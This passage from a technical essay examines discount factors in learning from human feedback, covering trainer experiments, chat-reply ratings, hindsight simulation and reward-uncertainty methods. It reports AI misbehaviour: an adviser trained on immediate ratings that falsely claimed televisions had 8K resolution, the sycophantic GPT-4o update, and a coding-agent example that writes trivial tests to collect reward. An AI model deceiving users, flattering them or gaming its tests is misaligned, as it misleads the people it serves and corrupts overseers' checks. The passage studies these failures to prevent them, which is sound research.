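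These trainers had taught agents that planned at γ = 0, so their feedback may have been suited to those agents. In a second experiment, each trainer taught an agent that already planned with the γ being tested. The agent had to get through a 30-square maze whose shortest route was 19 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each of five values of γ.

Performance again fell as γ rose. Agents at γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but not significantly more often than those at γ = 0.7. The trainers adapted their feedback to the agents. At γ = 0 they all gave more reward than punishment, and at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the agent responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers created at least one positive circuit.

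The groups were small, and later papers on the same experiment put the share of trainers with positive circuits at 67 and 87 percent instead of 83. But the two experiments had consistent results, and the mechanism predicts what Knox and Stone saw.

A high γ is harmful here only because the task ends at the goal. In Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), the agent went straight from the goal back to the start, so from its point of view the task never ended. Performance was then generally high at every γ below 1, with no clear effect of discounting, even at the 0.99 that had done very poorly when the task ended at the goal. Reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward, so the route through it was no longer at a disadvantage to a loop.

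Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also found evidence that high discount factors have an advantage in the continuing version of the task. At γ = 0, the trainer has to teach the agent what to do in every state, whereas at a high γ the trainer can communicate where the goal is, and the agent can find another route if something blocks the usual one. But performance fell when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, as many algorithms for larger tasks do. Positive feedback near the agent then encouraged it to stay where it was, even though the task never ended.

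A later study, *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), had no such trouble with high discount factors. It used a similar maze and values of γ from 0 to 0.99. In one version, the agent began with a reward function inferred from a single demonstration and needed fewer training steps as γ rose. However, one of the researchers did all the training and continued each time until the agent found the best route. Between 61 and 82 percent of the feedback was negative, depending on the method and γ. An expert who mostly punishes mistakes creates few positive circuits, so these results are compatible with Knox and Stone's explanation.

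Comparisons avoid the problem of excessive praise, because a rater who picks the better of two clips doesn't say whether either was good. But they can still produce positive circuits. As described earlier, comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine whether an extra step is good or bad under a partial-return model, so the fitted reward may be positive on average for reasons unrelated to the rater. If it averages 0.5 per step, raising the planning factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of wandering forever from 5 to 50, and the agent will then prefer wandering to a reward of 20 for reaching the goal.

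## Rating single replies from chat models

A rater who compares chat replies reads one prompt and two replies, then picks the better reply. Discounting can still matter here because time is involved at three scales. The model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each reply also affects what the user asks next. And the user may act on the advice, with effects that appear days after the conversation ends.

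### Tokens within a reply

Most developers treat the whole reply as one action. In the standard setup Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one reply, the reward model gives the finished reply a single score, and γ is 1 across tokens.

With a discount factor (γ) below 1, the algorithm would favour the shorter of two equally good replies with a positive reward, whatever the rater thought about length. If the reward arrives with the last token and γ is 0.99 per token, the first token of a 100-token reply is credited with 37 percent of the reward, and the first token of a 500-token reply with less than 1 percent.

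Some researchers nevertheless discount within a reply. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each token in a reply, DPO divides the token's probability under the new model by its probability under the original model. The reply's score is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios, and training pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's. Shao and colleagues multiply the term for token t by γᵗ, so early tokens count for more.

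Of the decay factors tested on three open models, γ = 0.98 worked best, and values slightly above 1 did worse than ordinary DPO. Decay raised the win rate of a version of Google's Gemma 2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 56.7 to 66.4 percent. Human evaluators compared 200 pairs of replies to these requests. They preferred the model trained with decay 107 times and the one trained without it 31 times, and called the rest ties.

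This score has the same form as a discounted partial return, but a discount factor of 0.98 per token describes no one's patience well. The weight halves every 34 tokens, or about six seconds of reading, and the 200th token gets less than 2 percent of the full weight. A rater who judged this way would give almost no weight to a wrong answer at the end of a long explanation.

Shao and colleagues justify the decay by how training works. Ordinary DPO changes a model's predictions most at the early tokens, and the later tokens are already easy to predict from the text before them. DPO also tends to make replies longer, which the decay counteracts. The paper's theoretical analysis evaluates the trained model at γ = 1, and the evaluators judged complete replies, so the decay resembles the guidance discount factor described earlier, which can differ from the task's own discount factor. A designer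 can therefore choose the decay's γ by testing which value gives the best results, but that value isn't an estimate of the rater's discount factor.

### Turns within a conversation

Suppose a user asks a chat model to plan a trip but doesn't mention a budget. The model can guess the budget and write an itinerary worth 4 to the user now. The user then has to correct it, and the next reply is worth 3. Alternatively, the model can ask about the budget. The question is worth 0, but the next reply is worth 9.

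With a discount factor of γ per turn, guessing is worth 4 + 3γ and asking a question is worth 9γ. The two are equal at γ = 2/3, so the user prefers the question only if they are patient enough for their γ to be above 2/3.

Standard training leaves out the second turn. Developers draw prompts from a fixed dataset, and the model's reply doesn't determine the next prompt. The algorithm favours the reply with the highest score for the current turn.

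Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if the score is a reward, choosing replies by score alone amounts to setting γ to 0. The long-run value of a reply is its reward plus γ times the value of the situation it leads to, so setting γ to 0 ignores everything after the reply. In the trip example, this teaches the model to guess. They criticize the published methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 for setting γ to 0 without explanation.

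The choice of γ can change which reply is best, unless the conversation ends after one reply or the next prompt would be the same whatever the model wrote. The ratings don't help to choose a better value, because under partial return a comparison of single replies contains no information about γ.

### Ratings as judgements of the long run

Knox and colleagues offer another interpretation under which the same training method makes sense. Raters may already consider where a reply leads. If they judge by regret, the fitted score estimates the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of a single reply's regret. This advantage is 0 for the best reply in a given situation and negative for every other reply.

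The fitting procedure is the same under both interpretations. But if the fitted function is the optimal advantage, the highest-scoring reply is by definition the best one for the long run. Choosing replies greedily is then correct, and the designer doesn't have to assume any γ.

The table applies both interpretations to the trip example.

| What the rater scores | Score for guessing | Score for asking | Rater picks "ask" | Greedy training teaches the model to |
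|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current turn | 4 | 0 | 2% | guess |
| Optimal advantage, rater's γ = 1 | −2 | 0 | 88% | ask |
| Optimal advantage, rater's γ = 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 27% | guess |

The last row shows that the rater's own discount factor is still part of the score, where the designer can't see or change it. This is an advantage for a designer who wants to follow the rater's preferences, but a problem for one who thinks raters are too impatient, because the training procedure has no γ that would correct for their impatience.

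Knox and colleagues also prove that planning ahead would do no harm if the optimal advantage function were exact. The best available score is 0 in every situation, so the future adds nothing to the value of a reply, and every planning discount factor gives the same best policies.

A fitted function isn't exact, however. Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to that prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. The extra 5 doesn't affect a greedy model, but it rewards a model that plans over several turns for steering the conversation towards that prompt. As with the positive circuits described earlier, the model may then gain by prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated grid tasks, where an agent that planned with fitted advantages could end up seeking or avoiding the end of the task for no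 good reason. A designer worried about γ = 0 therefore can't fix the problem just by raising the discount factor used for planning.

The argument for greedy training depends on how raters judge. The main human evidence for regret comes from the delivery game, whose players knew the rules and the rewards, but a rater of chat replies has to imagine a stranger's next question and the model's answer. In a short talk on the same work, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) presents it as a hypothesis that these raters judge by regret.

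Raters also need an accurate idea of how well the model will reply later. A rater who judges by optimal advantage assumes that everything after the current reply goes as well as possible. If the model would make poor use of the user's answer about their budget, so that its next reply is worth 5 instead of 9, asking is worth less than guessing even at γ = 1, but a rater who imagines a perfect assistant will still reward the question.

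### Telling the two interpretations apart

Comparing segments of more than one reply would distinguish the two interpretations, because they then call for different algorithms. As Knox notes, a partial-return model with γ = 0 ignores every reply after the first. Raters would surely respond to the second reply too, so this model couldn't describe them. Under the optimal-advantage interpretation, the designer adds up the scores of all the replies in the segment.

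This wouldn't rule out partial return with a higher γ. A sharper test would keep the two replies fixed but tell half the raters that the user will leave after reading the reply, and the other half that the user has time to continue. In the trip example, a rater who scores only the current turn picks the question 2 percent of the time in both groups. A patient rater who judges by optimal advantage picks it 2 percent of the time when the user is about to leave and 88 percent of the time otherwise. Knox and colleagues didn't run this kind of test in their 2024 experiments, since they simulated all the preferences.

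### Comparing whole conversations

Designers can rely less on raters' foresight by showing them how the conversation turned out. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) tested this in simulated educational dialogues, with an AI model as the rater. Every method that learned from comparisons of whole conversations significantly outperformed the methods that learned from single turns. The researchers suspect that models of single-turn preferences are very inaccurate because it is hard to judge how one reply affects a whole conversation.

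That explanation suggests that ratings of single replies may not reliably account for long-term effects. But it is a conjecture about an AI rater, and the model that supplied the feedback also evaluated some of the final results. Human raters might have more or less foresight.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on longer conversations, describes two other methods that extend DPO beyond single replies. DMPO adapts it to agents that take several turns to finish a task, and M-DPO learns preferences over several turns.

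Whole conversations take longer to read, and a single choice between two of them doesn't show which turn made the difference. As with long clips, raters may remember the last turns best, and the inference discount factor matters again if the designer splits the score into a reward for each turn. The conversation also usually ends before the user has tried the advice.

### Three reasons for a short-sighted rating

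Suppose a user shows a chat model a weak business plan. A flattering reply is worth 2 to the user now but leads to a loss of 3 next month. A candid reply is worth 1 now and has no later effect. A rater who prefers the flattering reply may give no weight to next month, may not foresee the loss, or may have been asked to judge only the reply itself.

Under the logistic preference model, all three kinds of rater choose the flattering reply 73 percent of the time, so these choices don't distinguish them. The three kinds of rater respond differently when the designer changes what they know or what the question asks.

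| Why the rater favours flattery | Original question | Same question, but the rater learns of the loss first | New question: which reply helps the user more overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives next month no weight | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Doesn't foresee the loss | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| Answers only about the reply itself | 73% | 73% | 12% |

Raters may ignore a reply's later effects because they give next month no weight, because they lack information about those effects, or because the question they were asked doesn't cover them. Only the first reason is discounting. Fitting a low discount factor in the other two cases would misrepresent a lack of information or a narrow question as impatience.

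The rater has to know about the loss before choosing. If the designer waits a month and asks again, the loss is no longer in the future, so even a rater who originally gave it no weight may now regret the choice. A lower rating after the loss could therefore reflect either impatience or poor foresight.

### Ratings with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters can't foresee the outcome. In its main simulation, a chat model advises a shopper on three products. The model sees each product's price and features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product cheaply. A larger language model plays both the shopper and the rater.

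When the researchers trained the adviser on ratings given right after the conversation, the shopper's satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The adviser learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. The rater might learn that the television doesn't have 8K resolution after all. The adviser's claims no longer affect the rater's belief about whether the product is suitable, so the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the adviser's own model of the world generates the outcomes.

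They then tested the two trained advisers on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their needs. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
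| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The advisers' first ratings were almost the same, although one adviser was much worse for its users, so immediate ratings clearly don't measure optimal advantage in this setting. But the setting is a hard test of foresight, because the shoppers could learn about the products only from the adviser. Someone rating an explanation of algebra can check more of it on the spot.

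The results also show little about discounting. Liang and colleagues define utility as a discounted sum of later rewards, but the experiment has a single outcome, which buyers learn in the same session. Impatience can't plausibly explain a drop of more than a point over such a short time, but the buyers' earlier false belief can.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected second ratings in everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chat models on topics such as shopping, travel and homework. When a related email later appeared in their inbox, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

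People often changed their minds about a reply, and usually came to think less of it. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chat model had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. In interviews, participants said they changed their minds because they had checked the answer or tried it out, not because time had passed. Impatience is also an unlikely cause. At a discount rate like the 0.006 per day from the earlier $55 question, a 44-hour delay lowers a reward's weight by only about 1 percent.

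The sample is too small to show how common this is. Trust was the only one of five dimensions that changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and with five tests, one result that close to the threshold could easily be due to chance. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that hindsight bias could have influenced the second ratings. The study is stronger evidence that designers can collect delayed ratings than that delayed ratings are more accurate.

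Repeating a question also doesn't show why an answer changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's choices about hypothetical kidney allocations over several days and found that many preferences were unstable. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't reveal people's reasons and that designers need to ask for them.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

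In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

On May 2, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

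Tests before the release hadn't revealed the problem. Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users.

This is the best-known case of immediate approval making a chat model worse, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The case also doesn't show that users were impatient. Some may have enjoyed the flattery and cared little about its effects, while others may not have recognised it.

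The buttons also did not collect ratings of later effects. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu, who found that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages simple, frequent ratings of performance. A user who presses thumbs-up on Monday has no natural occasion to report on Friday that the advice failed. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, would help with both missing information and narrow questions. But the company would still have to decide how much a user's satisfaction on Friday should count relative to Monday's.

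### Giving less weight to biased answers

Instead of collecting new ratings, a designer can try to find the unreliable ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. They then multiply the difference in reward by a number β between 0 and 1, which is lower when bias is more likely:

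P(reply 1 preferred) = logistic(β × (reward 1 − reward 2)).

For a reward difference of 2, the formula predicts that the rater will choose the higher-reward option 88 percent of the time at β = 1 but only 55 percent of the time at β = 0.1. A choice with a low β therefore has little influence on the fitted reward.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The original model gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to about 2 percent, while training with a separate β for each choice raised it to 68 percent.

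Horter and colleagues mention short-sighted reasoning and hyperbolic discounting as possible rater errors but don't report a separate result for either. How well the method worked depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was below 55 percent, the method improved results by at most one percentage point. Short-sightedness may be especially hard for a judge to recognise, because the judge has to predict the consequences the rater overlooked.

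Lowering β also can't correct a wrong answer. The method worked because a quarter of the simulated choices were unbiased. When the researchers reduced this share to a sixth, the rate of unbiased answers fell from 68 to 54 percent. If nearly all raters overlook next month's loss, the model has few choices from which to learn that candour is better. In that case, showing raters the loss would work better.

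Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-standing psychological research shows that people are less rational. That defence is fairly strong for errors in judging probability, where there is a correct answer. It is weaker for impatience, because a user who wants a quick guess instead of a question about the budget may fully understand the tradeoff.

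## Choosing a discount factor when the rater's is unknown

A designer who doesn't know the rater's discount factor still has to use some value for inference and planning. Sometimes the designer can set up the task so that every value leads to the same policy.

### Tasks where γ makes no difference

Suppose a robot has exactly 100 steps to clean a table, and raters compare only photographs of the finished tables. All of the reward then comes at the last step. Discounting multiplies every run's score by γ⁹⁹, so the runs rank in the same order at any γ above 0. Using a lower discount factor to infer the rewards makes them larger but doesn't change the best policy, so the designer can use γ = 1.

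This works only if all runs have the same length and nothing before the end earns a reward. If the robot can stop early, γ affects how much a quick finish is worth. If raters also care about broken plates, γ affects how much an early breakage counts compared with a late one.

Like whole conversations, complete runs take longer to rate, and their ratings don't show which action mattered. The rater's own discounting can still affect how they judge the outcome. If the robot used a harsh cleaner, the rater has to decide how much next year's damage to the table matters today.

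For tasks that never end, the designer can maximise the long-run average reward per step, which involves no discount factor. Researchers are still developing algorithms for this. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026), for example, bounds the error from planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the bound shrinks geometrically as that number grows.

But average reward assumes unlimited patience, as does the limit Marklund and Van Roy use for bootstrapped return. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step from the start, while another earns nothing for 10,000 steps and then 1 per step forever. Both have a long-run average of 1, so the criterion ranks them equally, although nearly every rater would prefer the first.

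### Trying several values

In most tasks γ could matter, and the most direct way to find out is to repeat the training with several values:

1. Choose four or five values, including 1. Space them by half-life, because the step from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the horizon far more than the step from 0.8 to 0.9.
2. Fit a reward function under each value and check how well it predicts comparisons that the fitting procedure didn't use.
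3. Train policies on each fitted reward with the same γ, using several random seeds.
4. Compare what the policies do in the same situations, including some with delays that never occurred in the clips.
5. Where the policies differ, show raters the competing behaviours and ask which they prefer.

The earlier coin-and-treasure example shows why the fourth step matters. In the clips, the treasure always came five steps after the coin, and raters slightly favoured the coin. The table shows what the agent learns when the designer uses the same γ for inference and planning.

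| γ | Learned reward for the treasure | Choice when the treasure is five steps further away | Choice when both are equally near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.70 | coin | treasure |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | coin | treasure |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | coin | treasure |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | coin | coin |
| 1 | 0.89 | coin | coin |

All five models fit the comparisons equally well, and their policies agree in the situation shown in the clips but disagree when the coin and the treasure are equally near. The designer can find out which model is right by asking raters about that case, where discounting affects both options equally. If the treasure is worth 1.5, raters will choose it 62 percent of the time, and about 130 answers are enough to distinguish this from an even split.

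Several results should worry a designer:

- The models predict new comparisons equally well, but the policies differ. The data then leave γ open, and the task depends on it.
- The agent starts to circle or puts off finishing as γ rises. This suggests a positive circuit in the learned reward.
- Policies trained with the same γ but different seeds differ as much as policies trained with different γ. The sweep is then too noisy to show anything about discounting.

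The policy can also change suddenly between neighbouring values of γ. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that places extra value on gathering information with one that plans only for reward, at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. In two of the three tasks, the agents did equally well at the two lower values. At 0.99, the information-gathering agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. A designer who tested only up to 0.95 would have concluded that the two methods performed equally well in these tasks.

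If all the policies agree, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the choice of γ doesn't matter. Each fit finds only one of the reward functions that may explain the data, and Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that others could lead to very different behavior. The sweep also covers only exponential discounting, so it may miss an error that arises when raters discount hyperbolically.

### Preparing for the worst case

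When the policies disagree and no more comparisons are available, the designer can pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the designer thinks that γ is either 0.9 or 1. The coin is worth 1 in both cases, while the treasure is worth 0.89 if γ is 0.9 and 1.5 if γ is 1. Taking the coin could lose 0.5 and taking the treasure could lose only 0.11, so the cautious choice is the treasure.

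In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this idea for reward learning in general. They use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the data. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose whatever minimises the largest loss over the set.

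Minimizing the worst-case loss can lead to choosing an action that isn't optimal under any feasible reward function. Suppose one feasible reward function gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Choosing either of the first two actions could give a value 1 below the best available, while the third is only 0.5 below it under both reward functions.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this approach to a narrower problem than planning: estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return between the two policies across all feasible reward functions, then reports the midpoint. The error is at most half the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

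Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of item on a three-lane road. One policy always tries to move right and the other always tries to move left. Alice values the first policy 0.39 more than the second. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible values for this difference ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward function could have led to an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers, and a single fitted reward would not have shown this.

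Rob-ReL has no discount factor and assumes a fixed number of steps, but the framework allows the reward for the same event to differ from step to step. A reward that shrinks by 10 percent per step is equivalent to a constant reward with γ = 0.9, so complete runs could be compared without specifying γ. The unknown discounting would be part of the unknown reward. Lazzati and Metelli didn't test this extension of the framework, and it would make the feasible set much larger, so the worst-case error could be too large for the result to be useful.

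Fixing γ is a stronger assumption about the feedback than leaving it unknown. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stronger assumption shrinks the feasible set and lowers the calculated worst-case error, but adds an error of unknown size if the assumption is false. A designer who fixes γ at 1 may therefore report a small error only because the calculation leaves out the main source of uncertainty.

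The worst case may also be very unlikely. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 90 percent to γ = 1 and 10 percent to γ = 0.9. The average loss is then 0.05 for the coin and about 0.10 for the treasure, so minimising it favours the coin, while minimising the worst-case loss favours the treasure. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities. Designers with good evidence about γ should probably use that evidence, but most have little, and the average then depends on a guess.

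### Checking a reward and γ against a ranking

Designers can also check whether a candidate reward function and planning factor together rank behaviours in the same order as a person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares several behaviours, and the designer calculates the discounted return of each. The coefficient is

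(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs where the person prefers the one with the higher return, and Q is the number where the person prefers the one with the lower return. X counts pairs where only the returns are tied, and Y counts pairs where only the person is indifferent. A score of 1 means that the person's order and the order by return agree completely, and −1 means that they are opposite.

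In the researchers' driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the safe trip and 10 percent chance of the crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

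Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding potential shaping at the γ under test doesn't change the coefficient, as long as tasks run forever and the behaviours in each pair start in the same way. A designer therefore doesn't reject a reward function over shaping that is harmless at the chosen planning factor. Shaping that fits a different γ can still lower the coefficient, which is useful because such shaping can also change the policy.

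The coin and treasure example shows how this could help when γ is unknown. Suppose a rater with γ = 0.9 ranks four runs from best to worst: treasure now, coin now, treasure after five steps, coin after five steps. The coin's reward is always 1.

| Reward for the treasure | γ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.89 | 1 | −0.41 |

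The ranking shows that the reward the designer infers by assuming γ = 1 is wrong, even if the designer then plans at γ = 0.9. But two different combinations get a perfect score, so a high coefficient doesn't identify γ. Ranking more behaviours, with a wider range of delays, would rule out more combinations.

The 2025 study tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. Their average workload rating fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study used rankings of 12 behaviours. Scores from samples of that size had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 behaviours, and samples of 25 raised this to 0.93.

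Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the rewards from the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the target 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't see it. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people its size is very uncertain. The work was still slow, as practitioners made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

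The researchers therefore also developed Soft-TAC, which trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Unlike the usual loss, Soft-TAC gives little weight to answers that the model gets badly wrong. In a racing game, agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for agents trained with the usual loss. In the lunar lander, the difference was not significant.

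Neither study shows that the coefficient can select a discount factor. In the grid world, all agents trained with γ = 0.99, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, not from a person. In the lunar lander, one of the researchers judged the clips, but participants changed only the reward weights. The coefficient is a promising way to check a discount factor, but nobody has yet tested it for this purpose with human raters.

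### Planning with a non-exponential discount function

If good evidence suggests that raters discount hyperbolically, the designer can try to make the agent plan that way too. Standard algorithms can't do this, because they look for a policy that depends only on the current state. A hyperbolic planner's policy must also depend on how much time has passed, because each extra step of delay lowers a reward's weight by a smaller fraction than the step before.

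Moghimi and colleagues give the policy this information and work backwards from a known final step. At each step, the algorithm uses the discount that applies between that step and the next. The resulting agent keeps to its original plan, like the resolute planner in the gym example.

They use a small grid to show that the form of discounting can change the best plan. The agent commits to one of six targets, and more distant targets take longer to reach. An agent that cares only about expected reward chooses the second target under exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, but the first under hyperbolic discounting at k = 1. For a moderately risk-averse agent, the same switch moves the choice from the third target to the fifth. Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps more heavily and later steps less, so it can favour either a quick but risky reward or a distant but safer one. A designer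 therefore can't assume that hyperbolic discounting always makes raters prefer earlier rewards.

The method requires a known, finite task length. For endless tasks, Moghimi and colleagues use the general discount function up to a chosen step, then exponential discounting, and prove a bound on the resulting loss. On Atari games, their agents outperformed those from the earlier hyperbolic method, which did not account for elapsed time.

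Planning is no longer the main obstacle to using a hyperbolic discount function, but the designer still has to find the right one. A curve can be wrong in more ways than a single discount factor can, and comparisons often don't determine even the discount factor. It makes sense to include one or two hyperbolic curves in the sweep, but it would be hard to justify replacing γ = 1 with a curve from a questionnaire about money.

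### When the planning factor should differ from the rater's

Even a designer who knew the rater's γ might want to plan with a lower one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent estimates from data how its actions change the world, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own can produce a better policy.

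The reason resembles overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward, so errors about later consequences can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one under some estimate of how the world works, so it becomes more likely that a policy looks best only because of an error in that estimate.

A low γ also has a drawback, because the agent ignores real long-term effects. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that intermediate values worked best, and that the best value was higher when the agent had more data. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern, and found that the best value was also higher when the agent had better prior knowledge.

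The loss from shallow planning depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the agent's model is accurate. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) gives a tighter limit. It uses the Blackwell discount factor, the γ above which the best policy in a finite task no longer changes. Any planning factor between that γ and 1 gives the same ideal policy, but higher values make estimation harder.

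Limiting the number of planning steps has a similar effect. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead an agent planned with a learned model in four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return in three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than at the standard setting of 6.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward and makes errors only about the world. But errors in a learned reward also grow with the horizon, as the earlier positive circuits show. This gives designers another reason to be careful with high planning factors, but not a reason to lower the inference factor. The designer should still judge the finished policy by the rater's standard.

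Some safety researchers shorten the agent's horizon for a different reason. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training an agent on immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent doesn't plan for later rewards itself, so all of its foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. Careful tests lead to a reward of 6 at the second step, while trivial tests lead to 10, because any program passes them. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 values these rewards at 5.4 and 9 and learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the second reward does not affect the first step. If the overseer rates careful tests at 5 and trivial ones at 1, the agent learns to write careful tests.

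This prevents schemes that need several steps to work, but not those that fool the overseer in a single step. It also prevents good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. As with ratings of single chat replies, the overseer's own discount factor can't be inferred from the score.

### Combining raters who disagree

The examples so far have assumed one rater. Suppose there are two, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, and the designer averages the weights they give to each delay. The last column shows the constant γ that would produce the same average weight at that delay.

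| Delay in steps | Weight for γ = 0.9 | Weight for γ = 0.99 | Average weight | Equivalent constant γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.954 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.305 | 0.977 |

The average of the two raters' discount functions isn't exponential, although each rater discounts exponentially. The impatient rater gives almost no weight to distant rewards, so the average at long delays comes mostly from the patient one. A designer who fits a single γ to pooled answers may therefore get a different value from short clips than from long ones, even with the same raters.

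The average also produces preference reversals. A reward of 1 now beats 1.05 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 0.945 × 1.05, or 0.99. But 1.05 after 51 steps beats 1 after 50, by 0.317 to 0.305. If the designer averages again once the 50 steps have passed, the reward of 1 ranks higher. In *Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) study this problem for committees, firms and households.

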